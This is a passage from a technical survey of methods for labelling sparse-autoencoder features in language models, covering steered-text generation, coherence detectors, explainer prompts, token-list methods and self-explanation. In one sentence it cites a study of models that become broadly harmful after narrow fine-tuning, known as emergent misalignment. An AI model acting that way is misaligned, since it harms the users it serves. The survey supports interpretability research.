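Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate the computation needed for three other ways to collect evidence for labels. The first, finding activating passages for Gemma-2 2B in 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, takes $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, or about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ per token. The second, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output matrix and lists the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. The third, TokenChange, clamps the feature while the model reads 32 random passages of 32 tokens and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

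They estimate that covering all of the model's neurons takes $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations for VocabProj and $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ for TokenChange, two to three orders of magnitude fewer than using activating passages. For SAE features, all three counts are about ten times higher. The TokenChange figure looks too low. At $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token, it is enough for about 8,000 tokens, which would cover only about eight features at $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ tokens each.

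The next table uses the same cost per token for one SAE with 65,536 features and an assumed 25 tokens per steered text. It excludes the SAE's computation and the instructions to the explainer.

| Evidence | Tokens the model processes | Operations | Tokens the explainer reads per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| VocabProj | None | $8 \times 10^{13}$ | 100 |
| TokenChange | 67 million | $8 \times 10^{17}$ | 40 |
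| 40 activating passages from ten million tokens, as in Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | $1 \times 10^{17}$ | 1,280 |
| 12 steered texts | 20 million | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | 300 |
| 72 steered and 36 baseline texts | 118 million | $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 2,700 |

Generating the 72 texts takes about twelve times as much computation as Paulo and colleagues' pass over their corpus, but a single H100, a common data-centre GPU, could generate them in about four hours. This assumes it runs at a tenth of its peak speed, which is about $10^{15}$ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

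The explainer would read 177 million tokens in total. If it has 70 billion parameters, like the one Paulo and colleagues used, this takes about 50 times as many operations as generating the texts. Labelling from activating passages also requires an explainer, which would read 84 million tokens. Once reading is included, labelling from 72 steered texts takes about twice as much computation as labelling from activating passages.

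Token lists need far fewer prompts and sampled texts, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that they can describe only what the vocabulary can express. A list of promoted tokens is unlikely to reveal that a feature turns a story into a first-person account.

Sampling in two stages can cut the cost by more than half. Sampling 12 texts for every feature produces about 790,000 texts. If a quarter of the features then need the full 72, that adds 1.2 million, for a total of about 2 million, compared with 4.7 million if every feature gets 72. The first stage has to include more than one kind of prompt, or it will discard features that act only in a particular context.

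## Incoherent text and themes that change with strength

Extra prompts and samples help only if the model writes text that an explainer can read. The model stays fluent when a feature is amplified slightly. As amplification increases, it begins to repeat itself, and eventually it writes strings of unrelated tokens. The theme can also change, so one feature may get different labels at different strengths.

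### How steered text breaks down

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) give a clear example in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their features come from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for two models. They asked Llama-3.1-8B "What's on your mind?" while adding one feature at whole multiples of its peak activation, from 0 to 10. At 3 times the peak, the model gave its usual answer about being a series of algorithms. At 5, it described itself as a floating island resort, with a floating bridge, floating houses and floating animals. At 7, it wrote little besides "is", "a", "island" and question marks.

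An explainer that read only the text from strength 7 might label the feature "asking what things are". One that read only the text from strength 3 might describe the model's normal behaviour, since that text shows nothing else. A judge in the same paper made this mistake with another feature, even though it had read the whole sweep. Without steering, Llama answered the question by saying it was "functioning within normal parameters". With the feature added at strengths 3 and 5, it said it was functioning normally, or just functioning. The judge concluded that the feature made the model talk about its own functioning.

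Loops mislead in a different way, by inflating how often a word appears. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature for buying and selling until the KL divergence from the unsteered model reached 1. The model continued "I think" with "comprar" (Spanish for "buy") three times, "buy" three times, a long run of "purchase" and finally several "rent"s. Once a word has appeared a few times in a row, a language model is likely to repeat it even without steering, so the feature may account for only the first few "purchase"s and the loop for the rest. An explainer that looks for what the texts have in common will still pick the most repeated word. That gives roughly the right label here, but in the island example it gives "is".

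The texts from the negative push were worse. At the same KL divergence, the model wrote long runs of zeros and ones after "I think" and runs of closing brackets after "We". An explainer could easily label these "binary numbers and code".

Danilov and colleagues require the theme to recur across prompts, but that doesn't remove this problem, because strong enough amplification can produce the same repetitive text on every prompt.

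Texts can also become too similar while remaining readable. Chalnev and colleagues built a steering vector to make the London feature more active in the model's writing. At a scale of 100, the model wrote about a portrait gallery, a family home in north London and a new series of *Sherlock*. At 160, nearly all the texts were about fashion shows, designers and art exhibitions. Someone who labelled the vector from the texts at 160 would probably write "the London fashion and art scene".

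*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) describes a similar problem with a "dog" feature in a Gemma model. Depending on the steering strength, the text mixed in unrelated concepts or showed the effects of steering too strongly.

### Detecting incoherent text

Fixed rules detect incoherent text with the least computation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen flag a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times in a row. These rules catch a text that repeats "purchase" six times in a row, but miss one that repeats whole phrases or puts commas between the repeated words.

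A second detector measures lexical diversity, usually with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The bridge is a bridge on the bridge" has five different words out of eight, so its ratio is 0.63. The ratio falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, and it also depends on the prompt. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore divide it by the ratio for unsteered text from the same prompts. They also count a text as intact if no sequence of five words repeats and its raw type-token ratio is at least 0.60. They chose these thresholds by inspection and didn't calibrate them against human ratings.

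A third option is to ask how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, this is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $p$ comes from the model without steering and the prompt counts as context. An NLL of 0.33 corresponds to a typical probability of about 72% per token, and an NLL of 2.2 to about 11%. It seems natural to treat a high value as a sign of broken text. But a loop is easy to predict, so its NLL can be low, while a fluent text in an unexpected voice can have a high one.

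The table shows how these three detectors performed on four sets of texts from Qwen3-1.7B. The "three features" are the disclaimer feature and two others related to philosophy and wonder, all steered at once.

| Push | Kind of text | Flagged by the rules | Diversity relative to baseline | NLL relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer feature, +500 | Mostly recycled phrases | 0% | 0.46 | 6.8 |
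| Feature 21165, +500 | Words separated by commas | 0% | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| Three features, −500 | Recipes and instructions filled with invented words | 4.2% | 0.56 | 4.4 |
| Three features, −1000 | Loops in some texts | 30.6% | 0.95 | 3.3 |

The rules flagged a substantial share of texts only in the last row. Diversity was almost normal in that row, perhaps because very short or garbled texts contain few repeated words. NLL did not detect the comma-separated words, which were nearly as predictable as ordinary text.

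Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that NLL "runs backwards", because it accepts repetitive junk and rejects real changes of voice. The table shows that it accepts repetitive junk, but the evidence that it rejects real changes of voice is weaker. They name two sets of texts as wrongly rejected, and their own checks found one of them, the disclaimer feature's text at +500, to be mostly broken and the other to be degenerate. A better test would be the NLL of a fluent text in a changed voice, such as the Gemma texts described below, but they don't report one.

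The last kind of detector is a language model acting as judge. Wu and colleagues have theirs give 0, 1 or 2 each for concept, instruction-following and fluency. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruct}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, but a 0 on any one score makes the combined score 0. Repetitive text that mentions the concept 50 times therefore gets a combined score of 0 if the judge gives it 0 for fluency. For an unlabelled feature, only the fluency rating is available, since there is no concept to look for yet.

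It's safer to compare a judge's coherence scores with its scores for unsteered text than with a fixed threshold. Chalnev and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rate the coherence and grammar of each text from 1 to 10. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, the score for unsteered text was only 0.64, possibly because each text stopped after 32 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. One of their steering vectors raised the score to 0.72, and they suspect it did so by putting more proper nouns into the text. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would have rejected the unsteered text and accepted the steered text.

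### One feature at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran the most detailed study of how a theme changes with strength. They began with the "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen. They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers per question at each of five strengths. They then counted disclaimers using a list of ten patterns, including "as an AI" and "language model".

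| Coefficient | Texts with a disclaimer | Flagged by the rules | Diversity relative to baseline | Intact texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Steering the feature in either direction lowered the rate of disclaimers. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, amplifying it should not have lowered the rate. At +500, the model answered the question about sentience by saying it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words associated with introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. At +1000, the model kept repeating the same contemplative words.

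The fall in disclaimers alone doesn't show that the voice changed, since an incoherent text won't contain a disclaimer either. At +500 the rules flagged none of the 96 texts, but only 12 were intact, compared with 89 at baseline. Most of the others started in the contemplative voice and then repeated their own phrases. The rise in introspective words shows that the feature pushes the model towards this voice, but part of the rise presumably comes from the repetition. The 0% at +1000 is even less informative, because none of those texts were intact.

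The disclaimer rate also fell on eight other open-ended prompts, from 23% at baseline to 2% at +500, and the contemplative voice appeared again.

An explainer could still find the theme in this damaged text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave 12 texts generated at +500 to two runs of Claude Opus 4.7, without telling it that the texts were steered. The prompts for these texts included a recipe for tomato soup and instructions for changing a tyre. Both runs returned the label "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". Two runs on the unsteered passages that most activated the feature also described introspective reflection. They didn't mention its spread to other topics, which they couldn't have seen because all those passages answered introspective questions. The labels therefore differ partly because the prompts differed.

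### The cleaner case in Gemma

The corresponding feature in Gemma-2-2B-it gives a cleaner result, but when steered negatively. On three introspective prompts with 12 samples each, 97.2% of the unsteered texts contained a disclaimer and 5.6% used a collective "we". At −200, every text used "we" and 61.1% still contained a disclaimer, so the new voice only partly replaced it. The model wrote sentences such as "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". Diversity was 0.98 of baseline, the rules flagged nothing, and 88.9% of the texts were intact.

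An experimenter who only amplified this feature would see ordinary text until the text broke down. At strengths of +100 and +200, the disclaimer rate stayed at 97.2%, because nearly every text already had one. At +400 it dropped to 55.6%, but diversity had fallen to 0.51 and no text was intact.

It's also unclear how a label should use the "we" voice. The model writes this way when steered away from the feature's direction, so the voice may reflect the model's other habits more than the feature. A label such as "suppressing this feature replaces the singular voice with 'we'" would at least separate the effect of suppression from what the feature represents.

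Amplification can work without breaking the text, as it did in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At +10, a feature for talk about AI's capabilities brought that vocabulary into 50% to 80% of the answers to each of three practical prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe. Diversity was 1.09 times the baseline, and 83.3% of the texts were intact. The push was 29% of the activation norm on the prompt, close to the 32% for Qwen at +500, so equal fractions of the norm don't guarantee equally readable text. The Llama SAE was also the only one of the three trained on the chat model itself, which may have helped.

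### A steady response and a breakdown

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use two more Qwen features to show how a change of theme differs from its alternatives. They counted how many of the 72 texts at each strength contained at least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "reality".

| Feature, by its top passages | Measure | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | Texts with a listed word | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
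| | Flagged by the rules | 6.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Metaphysical questions | Texts with a listed word | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| | Flagged by the rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 88.9% |

The "art" feature responds steadily, apart from a small dip at the end. The "metaphysical questions" feature first rises slightly and then collapses. At +1000, the rules flagged 88.9% of its texts as degenerate, so the listed words disappeared because the text became incoherent, not because its subject changed.

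The contrast is useful, but the evidence that the "art" feature's texts are coherent comes from the same rules that missed the recycled phrases in the disclaimer feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen later checked the texts whose vocabulary had shifted most. One set came from the "art" feature, and the checkers judged it degenerate. The feature's count of listed words may rise steadily even as its texts become unreadable.

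### The screen of 50 features

To find out how common changes of theme are, they ran the same five strengths on the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished philosophical answers from other text. This took 12,000 texts. For each feature, they collected typical nouns from its top passages and looked for a strength at which three conditions held:

- The share of texts with those nouns was at least 30 percentage points below its peak.
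- The rules flagged fewer than 10% of the texts.
- The NLL was less than twice the baseline.

They set the conditions before generating the texts. Only feature 21165 met them, and its texts were the comma-separated words in the table above. Another 11 features broke down, and 38 responded steadily or not at all. After they added minimums for diversity and for the share of letters in the text, no feature passed.

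The test also failed to find the disclaimer feature, the one case already known. Amplifying this feature raised the share of texts with its typical nouns to 97.9%, but the test required that share to fall. The feature's NLL was also too high.

They then tried a more general search, which compared the nouns in steered and unsteered texts and ranked the sets by how much they differed. Two language models, instructed to reject by default, checked each of the ten most changed sets that passed the coherence rules, and both judged all ten to be degeneration. The instructions made rejection likely, but other language models, which didn't know which texts were steered, described the steered set as looping or repetitive in eight of the ten cases. The disclaimer feature had ranked second in this search, so its texts were presumably among those rejected.

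Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore don't estimate how often a feature has a second theme. In Qwen, amplifying a feature enough to change the voice also made the model repeat itself, so the search had no readable text to find. They haven't run the search on Gemma or Llama, where text stayed diverse at the strengths that had an effect.

### Limiting the strength

The simplest remedy is to cap the KL divergence, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did by keeping their lower pair of targets. The higher pair scored about as well, so they couldn't have told from the evaluation scores alone that the text was degenerating. Their judge had to match a description to a set of texts, and a text that repeats "purchase" is easy to match to "purchasing activities". A cap on the first token's KL divergence can't prevent a loop that starts ten tokens later, and a low cap leaves some features with no visible effect.

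A more direct method is to search for the highest strength at which a grader still judges the text coherent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this for steering vectors taken from fine-tuned models, with a grader that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each text. The result depended much less on the grader than on the model being steered.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studies models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task, uses a fixed grid instead. It measures strength in units of the typical size of the activations. It first steers 1,000 features at a strength of 0.4. For the 40 that most strongly produce the behaviour under study, it then tries 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and keeps the highest at which the incoherence score is at most 10%. This takes 1,600 combinations of feature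 and strength, compared with 15,000 for a full sweep of all 1,000 features. The saving depends on knowing which behaviour to look for, and an experimenter with unlabelled features doesn't know that.

A binary search over 15 possible strengths takes up to four trials per feature. At 12 texts per trial, the search would require up to 3.1 million texts for an SAE with 65,536 features before the labelling starts.

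The highest coherent strength may not be the most informative. In Gemma, steering the disclaimer feature at +200 gives fluent text that looks like the baseline. In Qwen, a limit of 10% incoherent texts would rule out +500, and so lose the contemplative voice, if the judge counted the recycled phrases as incoherent. The search also assumes that coherence always falls as strength rises, but the scores from the judge that favoured proper nouns don't always follow this pattern.

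### Dropping bad texts

An experimenter can instead keep a strong push and discard the broken texts. For the Qwen disclaimer feature at +500, one text in eight was intact, so getting 12 usable texts would require generating about 96.

Discarding incoherent texts also biases the sample, because the discarded texts may be mostly ones that the feature affected. Suppose 40 of 100 texts show a theme, and 30 of those 40 are incoherent, compared with 5 of the other 60. Discarding the incoherent texts leaves 65, of which 10 show the theme, so the theme's share falls from 40% to 15%.

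Repetition can be a feature's actual effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe a feature labelled "punctuation and delimiter tokens (repetition patterns)". Amplifying it made Llama write about repetition and then produce long sequences of numbers. A coherence filter would remove much of the evidence for that label, so it's better to record how many texts the filter drops at each strength.

### Sweeping the strength

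In a sweep, the explainer receives text generated at several strengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 11 strengths and three open-ended prompts, with up to 200 tokens per answer. They instructed the judge to ignore repetition and gibberish at high strengths and look for a consistent direction, then kept only features that scored at least 3 out of 5 for interpretability. In the island example, the judge received text in which the theme appeared at strength 5 and broke down at 7, and it described the feature as moving towards floating islands.

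That is up to 6,600 tokens per feature, 22 times the 300 in 12 texts of 25 tokens. The instruction to ignore quality also has a drawback. Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly told their judge to go by the content of the texts and not their quality, and to look for words from the description that occur more often. This stops the judge from rejecting a useful text because it's clumsy, but it also lets one word repeated in a loop count as strong evidence. An explainer needs a narrower instruction that lets it overlook bad grammar but tells it to count a word repeated 20 times in one text as a single occurrence.

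When the theme changes within the readable range, the label should include the strengths at which each theme appears. One label for the whole sweep would either combine the themes or mainly describe the one with the most repetitive text.

Khan and colleagues found a link between decoder geometry and the strength a feature requires, which may shorten a sweep by helping an experimenter choose where to start for each feature. Their predictions of which features would be hard to steer scored between 0.61 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen3-8B, however, the geometry predicted only whether a feature could be steered at all, not how much strength it needed.

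## How a language model is asked to name the theme

Once the prompts and strengths are chosen, the experimenter has a set of steered texts for each feature. The explainer reads each set and describes what the texts share. A simple request for the theme can be enough, as it was when Claude named the contemplative voice from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's 12 texts. But such a request doesn't specify how many texts must share a theme or whether a faint resemblance counts. It also doesn't specify what to answer when the texts share nothing, and a language model asked for a theme will usually supply one anyway.

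Danilov and colleagues answer these questions in the prompt. Their explainer, steerinterp, describes the effect of steering and at the same time marks the texts that show it.

### What steerinterp reads and returns

In steerinterp, Qwen-3.7 Max names the theme. For each feature it receives 12 entries, one per prompt. Each entry contains the prompt, three baseline texts, three texts with the feature pushed in the negative direction, and three with it pushed in the positive direction. Of the 108 texts in total, 72 are steered, and these are grouped by prompt set and sign into six groups.

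The baseline texts let the model discount themes that come from the prompt. For example, the unsteered text for the elven archivist prompt already mentions old parchment and dried herbs.

The model returns a structured answer with these parts:

| Part of the answer | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Effect of the positive push | One to three sentences on what changes, and where the change is absent |
| Effect of the negative push | The same for the other sign |
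| Overall strength | None, low, moderate or strong |
| Verdict | Causal, weak, only degenerate, or none |
| For each of the six groups | Identifiers of the texts that show the effect, identifiers of the broken texts, and a note with a short quotation |

Danilov and colleagues themselves count the listed texts to apply their rule of ten texts out of twelve in at least two groups. They then read the language model's description of each feature that passes and assign the final tag, such as "childlike", by hand. This manual step is manageable for 529 features but not for all 65,536 in an SAE.

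### The instructions that shape the answer

The most important instruction is to look for one effect across all six groups. With early versions of the prompt, the model explained each group separately, for example as "more adjectives" in one and "shorter sentences" in another, so a feature could pass the 10-of-12 rule even though no effect recurred across the groups. Danilov and colleagues therefore tell the model that a feature does one coherent thing and that it should score every group against that one effect.

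When two unrelated effects compete, the instruction makes the model choose the more coherent one and mention the other only in a note, so the second effect never enters the counts. Danilov and colleagues don't claim that every feature has a single meaning, and they can still class a feature as indistinct when they read the answers. But a feature with one theme in stories and another in assistant replies will tend to get a label that covers only one of them.

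The rule also doesn't guarantee that a feature affects more than one prompt set, because the two groups that pass can come from the same set with opposite signs. For example, a feature would qualify if it made only the assistant's own replies more formal in one direction and more casual in the other, even with no evidence that it affects role-play or stories.

The prompt used by Danilov and colleagues gives the explainer mixed guidance about signs. It says not to assume that a negative push means "less of something", and to compare each direction with the baseline independently. But it also says, twice, that the two directions usually push the same effect in opposite ways. As a result, the explainer may describe an unclear set of negative texts as the reverse of the positive ones. Running the explainer once per sign, with the other sign's texts hidden, would avoid this but require a second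 call.

The model is told to list texts by identifier, which takes little effort and lets anyone look up, for example, text 2 of story prompt 4 and see whether the effect is there. A bare "11 out of 12" can't be checked this way. The model is not allowed to put a text on both the "effect" list and the "broken" list. This deals with one of the problems with loops, since a text that repeats "purchase" 20 times should go on the broken list and then can't count towards the ten.

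Danilov and colleagues also tell the model to leave a text unmarked if the change is weak or could have come from a different temperature, and to write "no clear effect" if the texts are unclear. They warn it about confirmation bias, which is a risk because the model proposes an effect and then looks for texts that show it, all in one answer.

A warning is weak protection against that. Paulo and colleagues use a stronger one in their own pipeline. They draw 40 prompts per feature, write the label from 10 and score it on the other 30. A similar split would work here. One call could name the effect from half of the texts, and a second call, given only the description, could mark the other half.

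### The check against human readers

Danilov and colleagues tested whether steerinterp marks texts reliably. They drew 25 labelled features at random from the three layers. For each feature, they sampled up to five texts that the model had marked as showing the effect and up to five that it hadn't, for a total of 191. A human annotator judged whether the effect was present in each steered text after seeing the model's note on the group, the baseline text and the steered text, but not the model's verdict.

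When the results were weighted to represent a randomly drawn text, the model had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.98, which means that the annotator saw the effect in 90% of the texts the model marked, and the model marked 98% of the texts in which the annotator saw it. Accuracy was 0.92. A second annotator, working alone on the same texts, agreed with the first on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance (about 53% here), was 0.85.

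Under the 10-of-12 rule, a precision of 0.90 means that a group that only just passes contains about nine genuine cases on average. If the errors are independent, all ten are genuine about a third of the time. This precision is good enough for deciding whether an effect exists, but somewhat loose for a feature right at the threshold.

So the model reads the texts faithfully, in that it finds the effect it described where a person also finds it. It is less certain that the model described the right effect, because the annotators had read its note, and someone told to look for a more childlike tone will notice one more readily than someone asked what changed. A harder test would have annotators write their own descriptions from the unmarked texts and compare these with the model's. The sample also included only features that already had labels, so it can't show how often steerinterp overlooks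 a feature with a real effect.

The check also doesn't show whether an effect is specific to its feature. A model could correctly mark every text that has more vivid prose even if hundreds of other directions had the same effect. Danilov and colleagues test this separately by steering along random directions.

### Labels from lists of tokens

Reading 108 texts is a lot of work for one label. A method that requires less reading gives the explainer only the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses.

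Gur-Arieh and colleagues get such lists from VocabProj and TokenChange. VocabProj treats the decoder direction $d$ as if it were the model's final residual-stream vector, normalising it and multiplying it by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

Each entry of $w$ is a token's score. In an invented example with two dimensions and no normalisation, let $d = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the rows for "war", "peace" and "the" be $(2,\ 1)$, $(-1,\ 1)$ and $(0.5,\ -1.5)$. The scores are 2.0, 0.2 and −0.9, so the feature promotes "war" and suppresses "the". Gur-Arieh and colleagues give GPT-4o mini the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and ask it for a description.

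They also tried using the SAE's encoder weights in place of the decoder direction, and the model's input embeddings in place of $W_U$. The version above generally did best, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. They chose a version by testing how well the labels predicted which *inputs* activate the feature, which is an odd criterion for a method meant to describe outputs.

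VocabProj leaves out every layer between the feature and the output. That matters little near the end of the network, but an early feature acts mostly through the layers that follow. TokenChange includes them, because it compares the model's logits on random passages with and without the feature clamped. Each token's score is its average change:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\ell'_{j,t} - \ell_{j,t}\right)$$

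Here $N$ is the number of token positions, $\ell_{j,t}$ is the logit of token $t$ at position $j$, and $\ell'_{j,t}$ is the same logit with the feature clamped. The explainer receives the 20 tokens with the largest logit increases and the 20 with the largest decreases.

The average hides effects that depend on context. Suppose a feature raises the logit of "war" by 5 after words like "trade" and "bidding", which make up 1% of positions, and has no effect on it elsewhere. The average increase is 0.05, so any token whose logit rises by 0.2 everywhere will rank above "war". A large increase in a token's logit also doesn't always make the model likely to write it. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies a rare token's probability by about 148, but the model will still practically never write a token that starts at one in a hundred million.

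Paulo and colleagues avoid both problems, though their method has drawbacks. They take ten passages in which the feature is active, cut each one at the first active token, and amplify the feature there. For each passage, they show the explainer the few tokens whose probability rose most, and by how much. A worked example in their prompt uses three openings. After an unfinished inequality, "4" gains 0.11 and "10" gains 0.04. After "For some reason", "one" gains 0.14. After a phrase about insurance accounts, "one" gains 0.10 and "more" gains 0.02. The example gives "numbers" as the correct answer and shows the explainer that it may ignore unrelated tokens such as "more".

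This evidence is compact enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to serve as the explainer. But Paulo and colleagues have to drop every feature active on fewer than 200 of their ten million tokens, whereas VocabProj and TokenChange can still describe those features.

| Evidence | What the explainer reads for one feature | Where the feature acts | Later layers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| VocabProj | 100 tokens | Nowhere; the direction alone | No |
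| TokenChange | 40 tokens | Random passages | Yes |
| Next-token lists, Paulo and colleagues | A few tokens and probabilities for each of ten passages | Passages that activate the feature | Yes |
| steerinterp | 72 steered and 36 baseline texts | Twelve fixed prompts | Yes |

The labels from all of these approaches also vary with the wording of the prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their output-based labels were sensitive to the prompt they gave the explainer. But their attempts to improve the VocabProj prompt, including versions with worked examples for each model, brought no significant gain.

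### What whole texts add

Some effects of amplifying a feature are hard to recognise from a list of tokens. When Danilov and colleagues amplified their "childlike" feature, the assistant introduced itself as "a really big helper, like a super smart robot", and the elven archivist described a robe covered in tiny little pictures of books and stars. A token list for this feature might well contain "really", "super" and "little", and an explainer could conclude that the feature promotes intensifiers or words for size. When the same words appear in a paragraph, they clearly belong to a child's way of talking.

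A feature's effect on format is also easier to see in generated text. Amplifying one layer 9 feature makes the model list further options instead of playing a character as requested. Each word in the list can be ordinary, so the evasion is visible only in the whole reply.

Stance, the position from which the model speaks, is perhaps the clearest case. Pushing another layer 9 feature in the negative direction doesn't change the subject of the story, but the model now announces the story instead of starting it directly, opening with "Okay, here's a short story about the last robot". The change is mostly in the opening words, so averaging over positions in random passages would probably hide it.

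Token lists have their own advantages. They come from the model's probabilities rather than sampled text, so if a feature raises "war" from 1% to 20%, the list shows it every time, even when the word doesn't appear in a given continuation. They can't fall into loops. They also show suppressed tokens directly, at the bottom of the list, while a reader of steered text has to notice that something is missing. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the explainer both ends of the list and don't separate promoted from suppressed concepts in the label.

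Whole texts add noise along with detail. A 25-token continuation contains a setting, a speaker, a mood and several nouns, any of which can recur across texts by chance. Using more texts makes such coincidences rarer, but reading the texts already takes far more resources than generating them.

A sensible approach is to collect the token list for every feature and generate whole steered texts only for features whose lists have no clear theme. Such a feature may do nothing recognisable, or it may change something that single words can't convey, and the steered texts can show which.

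### Asking the steered model itself

All these methods use a second model to interpret the first. In *Self-explaining SAE features* (August 2024), Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues instead have the model under study describe its own feature. They ask it for the meaning of the word "X" and supply the answer up to the point where the definition should start. While the model reads the prompt, they replace its activations on "X" at layer 2 with the feature's decoder direction multiplied by a scale. The model then completes the definition as if the direction were a word.

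A method closely related to steered-text labelling prompts the model with a question about the feature, so the steered text is already a label. Choosing the steering strength is a problem here too. At a low scale the model gives a range of contradictory definitions, and at a high scale it gives one like "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific", which fits any word.

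Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for signals that would pick the scale automatically. One is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the model's activations on the last token of the prompt at layer 16, which indicates whether the model has registered the feature. It keeps rising as the scale increases, even after the definitions have become generic. The other is the entropy of the first answer token, which measures the model's uncertainty about how to begin. It often dips at scales of about 30 to 50, where the best definitions tend to be, but is usually lowest at smaller scales. A weighted difference of the two signals, after rescaling, put the best scale among its top three much more often than either signal alone.

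For half of the features in a layer 6 SAE for Gemma 2B, they generated 32 definitions each, discarded those with low similarity, and had Llama 70B compare the rest with the labels on Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features. The two agreed for about 51% of features, or 54% when the comparison used only the top three definitions. They then read 100 of the disagreements by hand, once leniently and once strictly:

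| Verdict | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the Neuronpedia label is right | 9 | 21 |
| Both are right | 30 | 29 |
| Both are right, but the right definition isn't in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

In about a third of the cases, Llama had marked the two labels as disagreeing when both were right. The two methods look about equal on the strict reading, but the Neuronpedia labels were a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 had written them from a few top passages. Kharlapenko and colleagues also graded their own method.

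The gap between the lenient and strict columns comes largely from features for a particular word. For a feature most active on "compile", the model defined the concept without naming the word, which is half right. For a feature active on words that begin with "Char", it wrote about gifts, apparently from "charity", and about charming things, which would not let a reader recover "Char". Changing the request helps. When told to repeat "X" four times, the model often produced the token itself. Failures are also easier to spot with this request, because the output is usually a blank or the word "repeat".

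### Models trained to write the label

Self-explanation relies on an ability that nobody trained. Three groups have since trained it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted a feature's direction where the model would normally receive a word and trained the model to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. For 1,550 features left out of training, a language-model judge rated from 0 to 100 how similar the descriptions were to the Neuronpedia labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 when describing its own features. Without this training, it scored 40, even with the best of five scales chosen for each feature. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 59.

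Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own internals, because Qwen3-8B scored only 70 after the same training and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B only 64. But Llama-3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B both scored 77, and the 70B model rose to 74 after the researchers fitted a map from the small model's activations to its own. Higher scores seem to come from a shared or well-aligned activation space, which is easiest to get by using the same model.

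*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward to the explainer's training. After training on Neuronpedia labels, the explainer writes several candidate labels for a feature. Another model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the target model's SAE measures how strongly those texts activate the feature. The explainer then learns to prefer the label that worked over a similar one that didn't. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was about coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it did not activate the feature. The trained explainer's label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from that label activated the feature at 135.5, above its recorded maximum of 80.6.

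The reward depends only on what activates the feature, but the explainer's labels also matched steered text better. He et al. tested this by having a judge pick out the feature's own steered texts from three sets. In five of six model-and-layer settings, their explainer's labels beat all the others, including those that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from activating passages. A more precise description of the inputs apparently also gives some information about the output, at least for the features they sampled.

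In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use only the better Neuronpedia labels, which they select with a language model. They add the direction to a fixed prompt at the SAE's own layer and train only the layers after it. Labels from their best explainer, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52% to 81% of unseen features, depending on the test set, compared with 1% to 3% for the same model without training. The untrained model's agreement is far below what Kharlapenko and colleagues reported, probably because they tried 32 scales per feature, while Meng and colleagues apparently tried only one. After training, agreement hardly changed between adding the direction at 10% of the activation norm and at 100%, but it collapsed at 1%.

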